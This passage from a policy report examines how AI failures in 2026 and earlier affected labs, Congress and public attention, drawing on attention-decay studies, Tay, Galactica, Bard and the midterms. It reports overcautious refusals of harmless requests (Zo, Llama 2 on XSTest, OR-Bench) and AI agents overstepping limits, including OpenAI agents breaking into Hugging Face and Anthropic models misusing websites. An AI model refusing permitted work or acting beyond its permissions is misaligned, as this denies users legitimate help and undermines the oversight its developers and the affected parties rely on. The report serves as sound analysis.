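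| Date in 2026 | Federal action | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|
| June | Executive order on early access to models | In force, but voluntary for companies |
| June 12 | Export controls on two Anthropic models | Binding, but lifted within weeks |
| July 23 | AI Kill Switch Act | Not passed |
| August | Proposed containment language for the FRONTIER Act | Not passed |
| September 29 | White House accord | Voluntary |
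| October 9 | Demand that companies report incidents | Officials call it mandatory, without naming penalties |
| December 3 | Deadline for hiring auditors | Agreed by six companies under the voluntary accord |

### Rising capability, elections and staff warnings

Growing capability is the most serious rival explanation because it can cause both the failures and the responses. A more capable agent is more likely to find a way around a restriction, and its maker has more reason to guard it closely. Incidents and safeguards would then increase together even if the failures had no effect on companies' decisions. The June export controls fit this explanation well, since officials were responding to a model's capabilities rather than its past actions.

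But capability alone doesn't explain why OpenAI stopped some of its research runs in the days after the intrusion. Its models had been capable of hacking for months, and the company knew this from its tests. A better comparison would be a lab with equally capable agents and no public incident. Few such labs exist, because agents at Anthropic and Meta have also acted without permission.

The November midterm elections can't explain the labs' training pauses, but they may have affected Congress by giving candidates a reason to talk about AI and leaving little time to pass legislation before the vote. The lack of a law by December is therefore weak evidence that the failures had no effect on legislation.

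The effect of staff warnings is harder to separate from that of the failures. More than 1,300 employees of AI labs signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement calling for a slowdown, according to SmarterX. Labs depend on their employees, so these views may matter more to them than those of customers. But employees often hear about incidents before the public does, and some may have signed because of what they had seen at work. In that case, the failures influenced the labs partly through the warnings. Signature dates would help settle this, since anyone who signed before July 16 was not responding to news of the Hugging Face intrusion.

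## Are failures soon forgotten, or do they make companies too cautious?

Most people stop reading about a failure within days. In the best-known cases where companies withdrew AI products, they released similar ones within a year. Some companies become too cautious, but the caution lasts longest in small features that few customers miss. A failure can therefore be soon forgotten and still have a chilling effect, in which fear of blame stops useful or harmless activity.

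### How quickly attention fades

The economist Anthony Downs (1972) gave the classic account of forgetting in *Up and Down with Ecology*, which describes a five-stage "issue-attention cycle". At first a problem worries experts but not the public. A dramatic event then causes alarm, and optimism that the problem will soon be solved. Next, people realise how much they would have to give up to solve it. Their interest declines as they get discouraged or bored, and a newer problem draws their attention. In the last stage the old problem gets only occasional attention, though usually more than before the cycle began.

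Downs expected this pattern for problems that hurt a minority, come from something that benefits many people, and are no longer exciting. Harm from chatbots fits this description well because it seriously affects a small share of users, while hundreds of millions of others like the product as it is.

Researchers can now measure the decline from page views. Igarashi, Okada and colleagues (2022), in *A two-phase model of collective memory decay with a dynamical switching point*, followed daily views of English Wikipedia articles about earthquakes, air accidents, mass murders, terrorist attacks and the deaths of well-known people. They described the decline with this formula:

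S(t) = C₁ × e^(−βt) + C₂ × t^(−α)

S(t) is the number of views t days after the peak, as a share of views at the peak. The first term represents people who lose interest quickly, and the second represents those who stay interested longer. C₁ and C₂ set the sizes of the two groups, and β and α set how fast each shrinks.

For air accidents, the median β was 0.45 a day, which gives the passing interest a half-life of ln 2 / 0.45, or about 1.5 days. After ten days, only about 1% of it remains. Around then, the long-term interest becomes larger than the passing interest, and it shrinks far more slowly. With the median α of 0.31, about a third of the long-term interest on day 10 is still there on day 300.

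Suppose the passing interest in an accident starts at a million views a day. Using the medians, the article would get about 22,000 views on day 10 and 4,000 on day 300. Daily views would have fallen by more than 99%, but the remaining readers probably include many of the people who write laws, lawsuits and textbooks.

Attention faded at similar speeds in other records. *Hurricanes and hashtags* (2020) found that hurricane hashtag use by the faster-fading group halved in 1.3 days on average. *What Gets Media Attention and How Media Attention Evolves Over Time* (2017), which covers news in 196 countries, found that a topic typically stayed among a country's ten most prominent for one day.

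*Dynamics and Biases of Online Attention* (García-Gavilanes, Tsvetkova and Yasseri, 2016) found that online interest in plane crashes faded equally fast whatever the death toll. Among crashes with more than 40 deaths, though, deadlier ones drew more readers. At the same death toll, a crash by a North American airline drew about 50 times as many English-language readers as one by an African airline.

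None of these studies covers AI failures, and incident databases can't fill the gap. Richards and colleagues point out that a single volunteer often submits most of the reports on an incident in the AI Incident Database. One volunteer said they stopped searching when new articles no longer added anything interesting, or when they ran out of time. A fall in the weekly number of news reports attached to an incident may therefore only mean that the volunteer stopped searching. Search data for a name such as "Tay" or "Galactica" would be a better source, although data for "Gemini" and "Grok" would be harder to interpret because people also search for the products.

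New events can also bring attention back. García-Gavilanes and colleagues found that their model fitted badly when something newsworthy happened soon after a crash, such as the discovery of the flight recorder. *Hurricanes and hashtags* reports that a political fight over recovery money kept people talking about Hurricane Joaquin long after the storm. Lawsuits, leaked documents and official reports can likewise renew or prolong attention to an AI failure.

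### When the same failure returns

Forgetting a failure does little harm if the company has already fixed the fault, but some faults return. Microsoft's chatbot Tay posted racist messages in March 2016. The company programmed its successor, Zo, to avoid politics and religion, yet in 2017 BuzzFeed News reporters got it to call the Quran "very violent", according to Entrepreneur's *Microsoft's 'Zo' Chatbot Picked Up Some Offensive Habits*. Microsoft said it had corrected the errors.

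Google has had repeated trouble with false answers. Fifteen months after Bard's telescope error, the company added AI Overviews, summaries written by AI, to its search results. Fortune (2024) reported that users quickly found absurd ones, including advice on the health benefits of running with scissors. Later, when users searched for "disregard", the software seems to have treated the word as a command instead of something to look up. Google told reporters that AI Overviews were misinterpreting "some action-related queries", according to The Logical Indian, and it began switching them off for such searches.

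A company can remember a failure and still repeat it. Microsoft blocked so many topics in Zo that it clearly remembered Tay. Language models produce plausible text whether or not it is true, and Google could not have removed that weakness by trying harder after Bard. Waymo's cars also kept entering closed construction zones after a recall meant to stop them. It would be better evidence of forgetting if a company quietly dropped a test or safeguard it had added after a failure. Outsiders could look for this by comparing the safety reports for successive models.

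### Tay, Galactica and Google's unreleased chatbot

Tay, Meta's Galactica and Google's early chatbot are the usual examples of a chilling effect in AI, but each had a successor soon afterwards. We would expect a long gap if failures frightened companies away from a technology. The gaps were also short in two later episodes at Google.

| Company | Setback | What followed | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
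| Microsoft | Withdraws Tay, March 2016 | Tests Zo with the public, December 2016 | Under 9 months |
| Meta | Withdraws its Galactica demo, November 2022 | Gives researchers Llama, February 2023 | 3 months |
| Google | Bard's telescope error, February 2023 | Opens Bard to the public, March 2023 | 6 weeks |
| Google | Pauses Gemini's pictures of people, February 2024 | Restores them for some paying users, August 2024 | 6 months |

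Microsoft took Tay offline after 16 hours, but it did not give up on chatbots. *Microsoft Debuts Another Wise-Cracking Chatbot* (Vanian, 2016) reports that by December 5 it was testing Zo on the messaging app Kik. Microsoft was more careful with this release, starting on one app instead of Twitter. Zo also refused to discuss Donald Trump, Brexit or Black Lives Matter, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft's New Chatbot Zo Won't Talk Politics or Racism*. It later spread to Messenger, Skype and Twitter.

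Meta presented Galactica as a language model for science that could summarise papers and solve mathematical problems. Scientists found that it also wrote authoritative-sounding nonsense, and Meta removed the public demonstration after three days. Researchers could still download the model. Willison (2023) quotes a member of the Galactica team who blamed overwork rather than the technology. The eight people who built the model "lost situational awareness at launch" and released it without checks.

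Joelle Pineau, who led Meta's AI research, told VentureBeat that lessons from Galactica went into Llama, the company's next language model. Meta at first gave Llama only to researchers who applied for it, which was more cautious than a public demonstration. But in July 2023, eight months after withdrawing Galactica, it released Llama 2 for almost anyone to download and use commercially, sharing its models more freely than most of its competitors did.

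OpenAI released ChatGPT 13 days after Meta withdrew Galactica. ChatGPT also invented facts, but it became one of the fastest-growing products in history. Meta had offered Galactica as a tool for scientists, whose work includes checking facts, while OpenAI offered a general chatbot and warned that it could be wrong. Meta's experience evidently didn't discourage OpenAI, although 13 days was too short a time for it to change OpenAI's plans much.

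Google is the best evidence that fear of failure can delay a product. Google described its chatbot LaMDA in May 2021 but did not let the public use it freely. Two engineers who wanted to release the chatbot left and founded Character.AI. In December 2022, after ChatGPT's success, Google executives told employees that the company had more to lose than a start-up if its chatbot gave wrong answers, because people trusted Google's search engine.

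But Google had not yet had the failure it was worried about. Tay may have influenced its thinking, as may the risk that a chatbot's direct answers would replace profitable searches. It is much clearer that ChatGPT ended the delay, since Google announced Bard about ten weeks after ChatGPT appeared. Google still opened Bard to the public in the United States and Britain six weeks after the chatbot's telescope error.

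So competition seems to limit how long companies stay cautious about a major product, because a company that waits loses users every week if it has a popular rival but loses little if it has none. The end of the delay is therefore poor evidence that the risk had gone.

A delay also doesn't prove that a company was too cautious, because that depends on the harm it avoided as well as the benefits it gave up. Character.AI released the kind of chatbot that Google had held back, and families later sued Character.AI over the deaths of their children. Google was worried about wrong answers and its reputation rather than suicides, but its caution may still have prevented some harm.

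### Refusing harmless requests

Over-caution is easier to demonstrate in individual answers than in decisions about whole products. Quartz's *Microsoft’s politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one* describes more than a year of conversations with the chatbot, Zo. It responded with sympathy to "I get bullied sometimes", but refused to discuss religion when the user added "for being Muslim". It also dismissed a message about a song played at a bar mitzvah, but not one about plans to meet at church.

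The connection with Tay is unusually direct. Quartz noted that nearly all of Zo's blocked subjects matched the abuse that users had taught Tay to repeat. Microsoft did not confirm this, but it told Quartz that it used "checks and balances" to protect Zo from exploitation.

There were more precise solutions than blocking words. Tay failed partly because it had a function that let users dictate its posts, and partly because it learned from strangers immediately. Pandorabots, which hosts chatbots, prevents the second problem by requiring a person to approve anything a bot learns before the bot uses it with other people. Blocking words takes less work, but it can't distinguish an insult to Muslims from a Muslim child asking for help.

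Some of Zo's blocks became milder shortly after Quartz asked Microsoft about them. Excessive caution had become embarrassing too, and publicity could lead a company to correct it, just as it does with dangerous answers.

Google's response to another failure has lasted much longer. In 2015 its photo software labelled Black people as gorillas. Google apologised and blocked the labels "gorilla", "monkey" and "chimp". When the *New York Times* tested the software in 2023, it still couldn't find gorillas in a collection of photographs, and neither could Apple's. Few people need to search their photos for gorillas, so the block did Google almost no harm, while removing it risked repeating the insult. Apple may also have become more cautious because of Google's failure.

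*XSTest* (2023), by Paul Röttger and colleagues, tested language models for exaggerated caution using 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer program. Llama 2 fully refused 38% of them and partly refused another 22%, while OpenAI's GPT-4 fully refused only 6%. Without the standard instructions that Meta supplied with Llama 2, its full refusals fell to 14%.

*XSTest* can't establish why any of the models became cautious, because it compares different models at one time. Meta made both Galactica and the model that refused to explain how to stop a computer program, but such refusals do nothing about Galactica's main fault, which was inventing facts.

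Refusals of ordinary requests are much rarer. In May 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 refused about 0.07% of harmless requests in its tests. The two results aren't comparable, because Röttger and colleagues chose questions likely to confuse a model. A chatbot could answer nearly all everyday requests and still refuse innocent questions about medicine, weapons or religion.

*OR-Bench* (2024), a test with 80,000 harmless prompts that models might mistake for dangerous ones, found that models that rejected more toxic requests usually rejected more harmless ones too. The rank correlation was almost 0.9, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly. So a company that reacts to a scandal by making its model refuse more will probably also annoy many users whose requests are harmless, unless it finds a better way to tell harmless requests from toxic ones.

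OpenAI has come closest to admitting that it became too cautious. When Sam Altman promised a friendlier ChatGPT in October 2025, weeks after the Raine lawsuit, he wrote that the company had made it "pretty restrictive" because of concerns about mental health, and that this had made it less useful and enjoyable for many people without such problems. This is the company's own explanation. Measuring the change would require asking the chatbot the same harmless questions before and after the failure.

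### Nuclear power and gene therapy

People who fear a chilling effect often mention two technologies that a single accident supposedly stopped. One is American nuclear power. Utilities did not order another reactor for decades after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, on March 28, 1979.

But orders had collapsed before the accident. Utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 and only two in 1978, and they later cancelled every reactor ordered from 1975 onwards. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, interest rates were high, and reactors cost far more than expected.

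The accident still did damage. The regulator stopped issuing operating licences for almost a year and then required expensive changes, including to half-built plants. The accident may also have prevented a recovery in the 1980s. But American nuclear plants produced more than twice as much electricity in 1990 as in 1979, because utilities finished many of the reactors already under construction. France, where the state controlled the electricity company and wanted to replace imported oil, kept building reactors.

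The second example is gene therapy, which treats disease by giving patients new genetic material. Jesse Gelsinger, who was 18 and had a rare liver disorder, died on September 17, 1999, four days after researchers at the University of Pennsylvania injected him with a modified virus. The FDA halted the university's gene therapy trials in January 2000 and later restricted the lead researcher, James Wilson, from running trials on people.

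The rest of the field slowed but did not stop. Researchers around the world still began roughly a hundred gene therapy trials a year in the early 2000s. Investment dried up for a time, but Gelsinger's death can't explain all of the decline, because shares in all kinds of biotechnology companies crashed in 2000. In 2002, doctors in Paris found that a gene therapy for children without a working immune system had given some of them leukaemia. The methods of the time were dangerous, so slowing down was reasonable.

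The caution also helped to improve the technology. Wilson's laboratory turned to a different family of viruses, and one that it discovered is now used in Zolgensma, a treatment for a fatal muscle-wasting disease that the FDA approved in 2019. Nobody knows whether safer viruses would have been developed as soon if Gelsinger had not died. But any judgement of the caution should also consider patients who might have benefited from an earlier treatment, although they are much harder to count than victims of an accident.

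AI doesn't closely resemble either case. A regulator can stop the whole nuclear industry because reactors need licences and take years to build, whereas a chatbot company can usually release another model in months without permission. An accident would be more likely to halt AI if governments controlled who could train or release a model.

### Whether punishment discourages disclosure

Caution could also make companies disclose less. If a company that admits a failure suffers more than one that says nothing, the next company may keep quiet, and others will be unable to learn from its mistake.

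The incentive is easy to write down. A company that cares only about money discloses a failure if:

D < q × H

D is the cost of admitting the failure, q is the probability that outsiders would otherwise discover it, and H is the cost if they did. Suppose admission costs $10 million and exposure costs $50 million. The company will disclose only if it thinks the chance of exposure is above 20%. Regulators can lower D by reducing penalties for companies that report, raise H by punishing concealment, or raise q through inspections and audits.

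Aviation made it less risky for pilots to report mistakes after a disaster that a shared warning might have prevented. On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction and hit a mountain near Washington, D.C., and 92 people died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never received the warning. The Federal Aviation Administration then set up a reporting programme, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. So in 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish them, began collecting the reports. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty.

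Denmark provides a clearer before-and-after comparison. In 2001 it made reports by aviation staff confidential and protected those who filed them from punishment. Its air traffic controllers went from filing about 15 reports a year to more than 900 in the first year of the new system. The number of incidents can't have grown that much in a year, so fear had almost certainly kept controllers from reporting most of the earlier ones. The increase gave investigators far more incidents to study, but it doesn't prove that flying became safer.

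Evidence from medicine suggests that admitting mistakes need not be expensive. In 2001, the University of Michigan's hospitals began admitting errors to patients and offering compensation. A study by Allen Kachalia and colleagues (2010) found that new claims then fell from about 7 to 4.5 a month per 100,000 patient visits. Claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan, so the policy may not explain the whole drop, but there was no sign of the surge in lawsuits that hospital lawyers tend to fear.

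Gene therapy shows the risk of relying on researchers' goodwill. After Gelsinger's death, the National Institutes of Health reminded researchers that they had to report serious harm to patients. They submitted 691 cases from trials that used the same type of virus, only 39 of which they had properly reported before. The public failure increased disclosure because researchers suddenly believed that somebody would check.

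For AI companies, the evidence is mixed. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research by Jiang and colleagues, who found that share prices fell less after AI incidents when the company had already disclosed the risk. This fits the explanation for recalls, that investors who expect a problem have already lowered the price. But the finding is about warnings of possible harm, which are much easier to publish than an admission that something went wrong.

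The share of S&P 500 companies that disclosed AI as a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025. Yet companies revised their filings to reflect an incident in only 1% of the cases that Allmendinger and colleagues studied. Something similar happened in cybersecurity, where companies' risk warnings used to be associated with later breaches. That link weakened after the SEC issued guidance in 2011 and companies began to include warnings whatever their exposure.

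Disclosing actual harm seems more useful. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a study of American mines, where injuries fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial reports. But AI companies lack the inspectors and the standard way of counting injuries that mines have.

Recent cases suggest that admitting a failure doesn't always do an AI company much harm. Anthropic sold $81 billion of shares about six weeks after disclosing that its models had misused real websites. Cruise lost its permits partly because it had hidden what its car did. But the known cases are a poor guide, because a company that successfully hid a failure would not appear among them. Mengesha and colleagues list incentives to disclose among the biases that determine which incidents reach a database.

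A confidential system like NASA's would probably help AI labs learn from one another, but it would not help customers choose a safer product or give legislators a reason to act. As a compromise, the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, but not to the public.

### Who remembers

Newspaper readers forget a failure quickly because they have no reason to remember it, but bereaved families, regulators with open cases and company lawyers do, and they can act when almost nobody else is paying attention. Oregon and Virginia sued over Grok's images almost eleven months after the scandal began. By then, less than 1% of the attention would have been left if it had faded as it does after an air accident.

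Institutions set up at the height of public concern also outlast it. Downs argued that such agencies and programmes "almost always persist". Nine months after Three Mile Island, American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which they still inspect one another's plants. Carmakers improved in the years after large recalls, when most drivers had presumably forgotten the recalls.

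*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested this part of Downs's theory. Peters and Hogwood recorded 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation, and sorted them by subject. Activity usually peaked in one decade and then declined, but not to its old level. In the five areas they compared, it was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before it.

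That figure probably overstates the difference. Peters and Hogwood's "1970s" run until the middle of 1982, which adds two and a half years to the later period, while their "1930s" begin only in March 1933. Correcting for this reverses the result for transport, which peaked in the 1960s and had 2.2 changes a year before the peak and 1.8 after it. Welfare still shows a clear increase, from about one change a year to two. Peters and Hogwood also acknowledge that new organisations don't guarantee better policy.

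Still, the general pattern is plausible for AI. Cruise's failures were followed by rules that California used against Waymo when few people were still thinking about Cruise. A failure can influence companies long after the public has forgotten it if it leads to a rule, a test or an agency, but probably not if it produces only an apology.

### Polls and the 2026 midterm elections

Even if the public forgets each failure, repeated ones could gradually make people more worried about AI. Americans were uneasy about it by autumn 2026. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll quoted in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026), most voters said that the Trump administration and Congress were not taking AI's risks seriously enough, and wanted new regulations. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too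 slowly.

Only polls that repeat the same question over several years can show whether failures have a cumulative effect on public opinion. The Pew Research Center has asked Americans since 2021 whether AI makes them more concerned or more excited. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, then stayed at about 50% until mid-2025.

The timing of changes in public concern fits poorly with the idea that the effects of failures accumulate. Concern jumped when ChatGPT made AI familiar, then hardly changed in the two years to 2025, which included Gemini's historical images, false answers in Google Search, the first lawsuit against Character.AI and a ChatGPT update that flattered users. People may have become more worried without changing their answer, and the much larger incidents of 2026 came later.

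Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections, and supporters of regulation quickly claimed a mandate. Haven (2026) wrote in *Democrats Have A Mandate. They Can’t Repeat Congress’s Tech Governance Failures* that a majority of voters had taken a stand against the technology industry. Trahan (2026) argued in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that voters had backed limits on AI. Neither is neutral, since Janet Haven leads a research institute that campaigns for public control of AI, and Lori Trahan is a Democratic member of Congress who is sponsoring an AI bill.

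Transformer, a publication about AI policy, was more sceptical in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), judging that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also noted that campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly and that those in favour of safety did well. Even if AI changed few votes, these results may lead politicians to act as if it matters to voters.

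The 2026 midterm campaign was only partly about AI failures. *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale, identifies job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots as prominent issues. Only the last is closely connected with public failures. Data centres that raise local electricity prices and software that replaces employees are working as their owners intended. In late September, after a summer of incidents with AI agents, the only AI measure Congress could plausibly have passed before the election concerned electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

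Electricity bills also arrive every month, whereas a chatbot scandal usually returns to the news only when there is a new victim or lawsuit. Downs's theory predicts this difference, since people can't easily lose interest in a problem that keeps costing them money. Public concern about AI may therefore last longer than concern about any particular failure, but be less and less about failures.

The new Congress may still not pass a law. It wants stricter rules, but any bill must survive a veto by a president who prefers light regulation, as Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*. Haven expects the industry to spend heavily to win over the Democrats, and notes that both parties have given in to it before. The new members take their seats in January 2027, almost six months after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in by OpenAI's agents.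 If they pass a law on AI agents, the committee records should show whether they were still thinking about the break-in or mostly about jobs and electricity.
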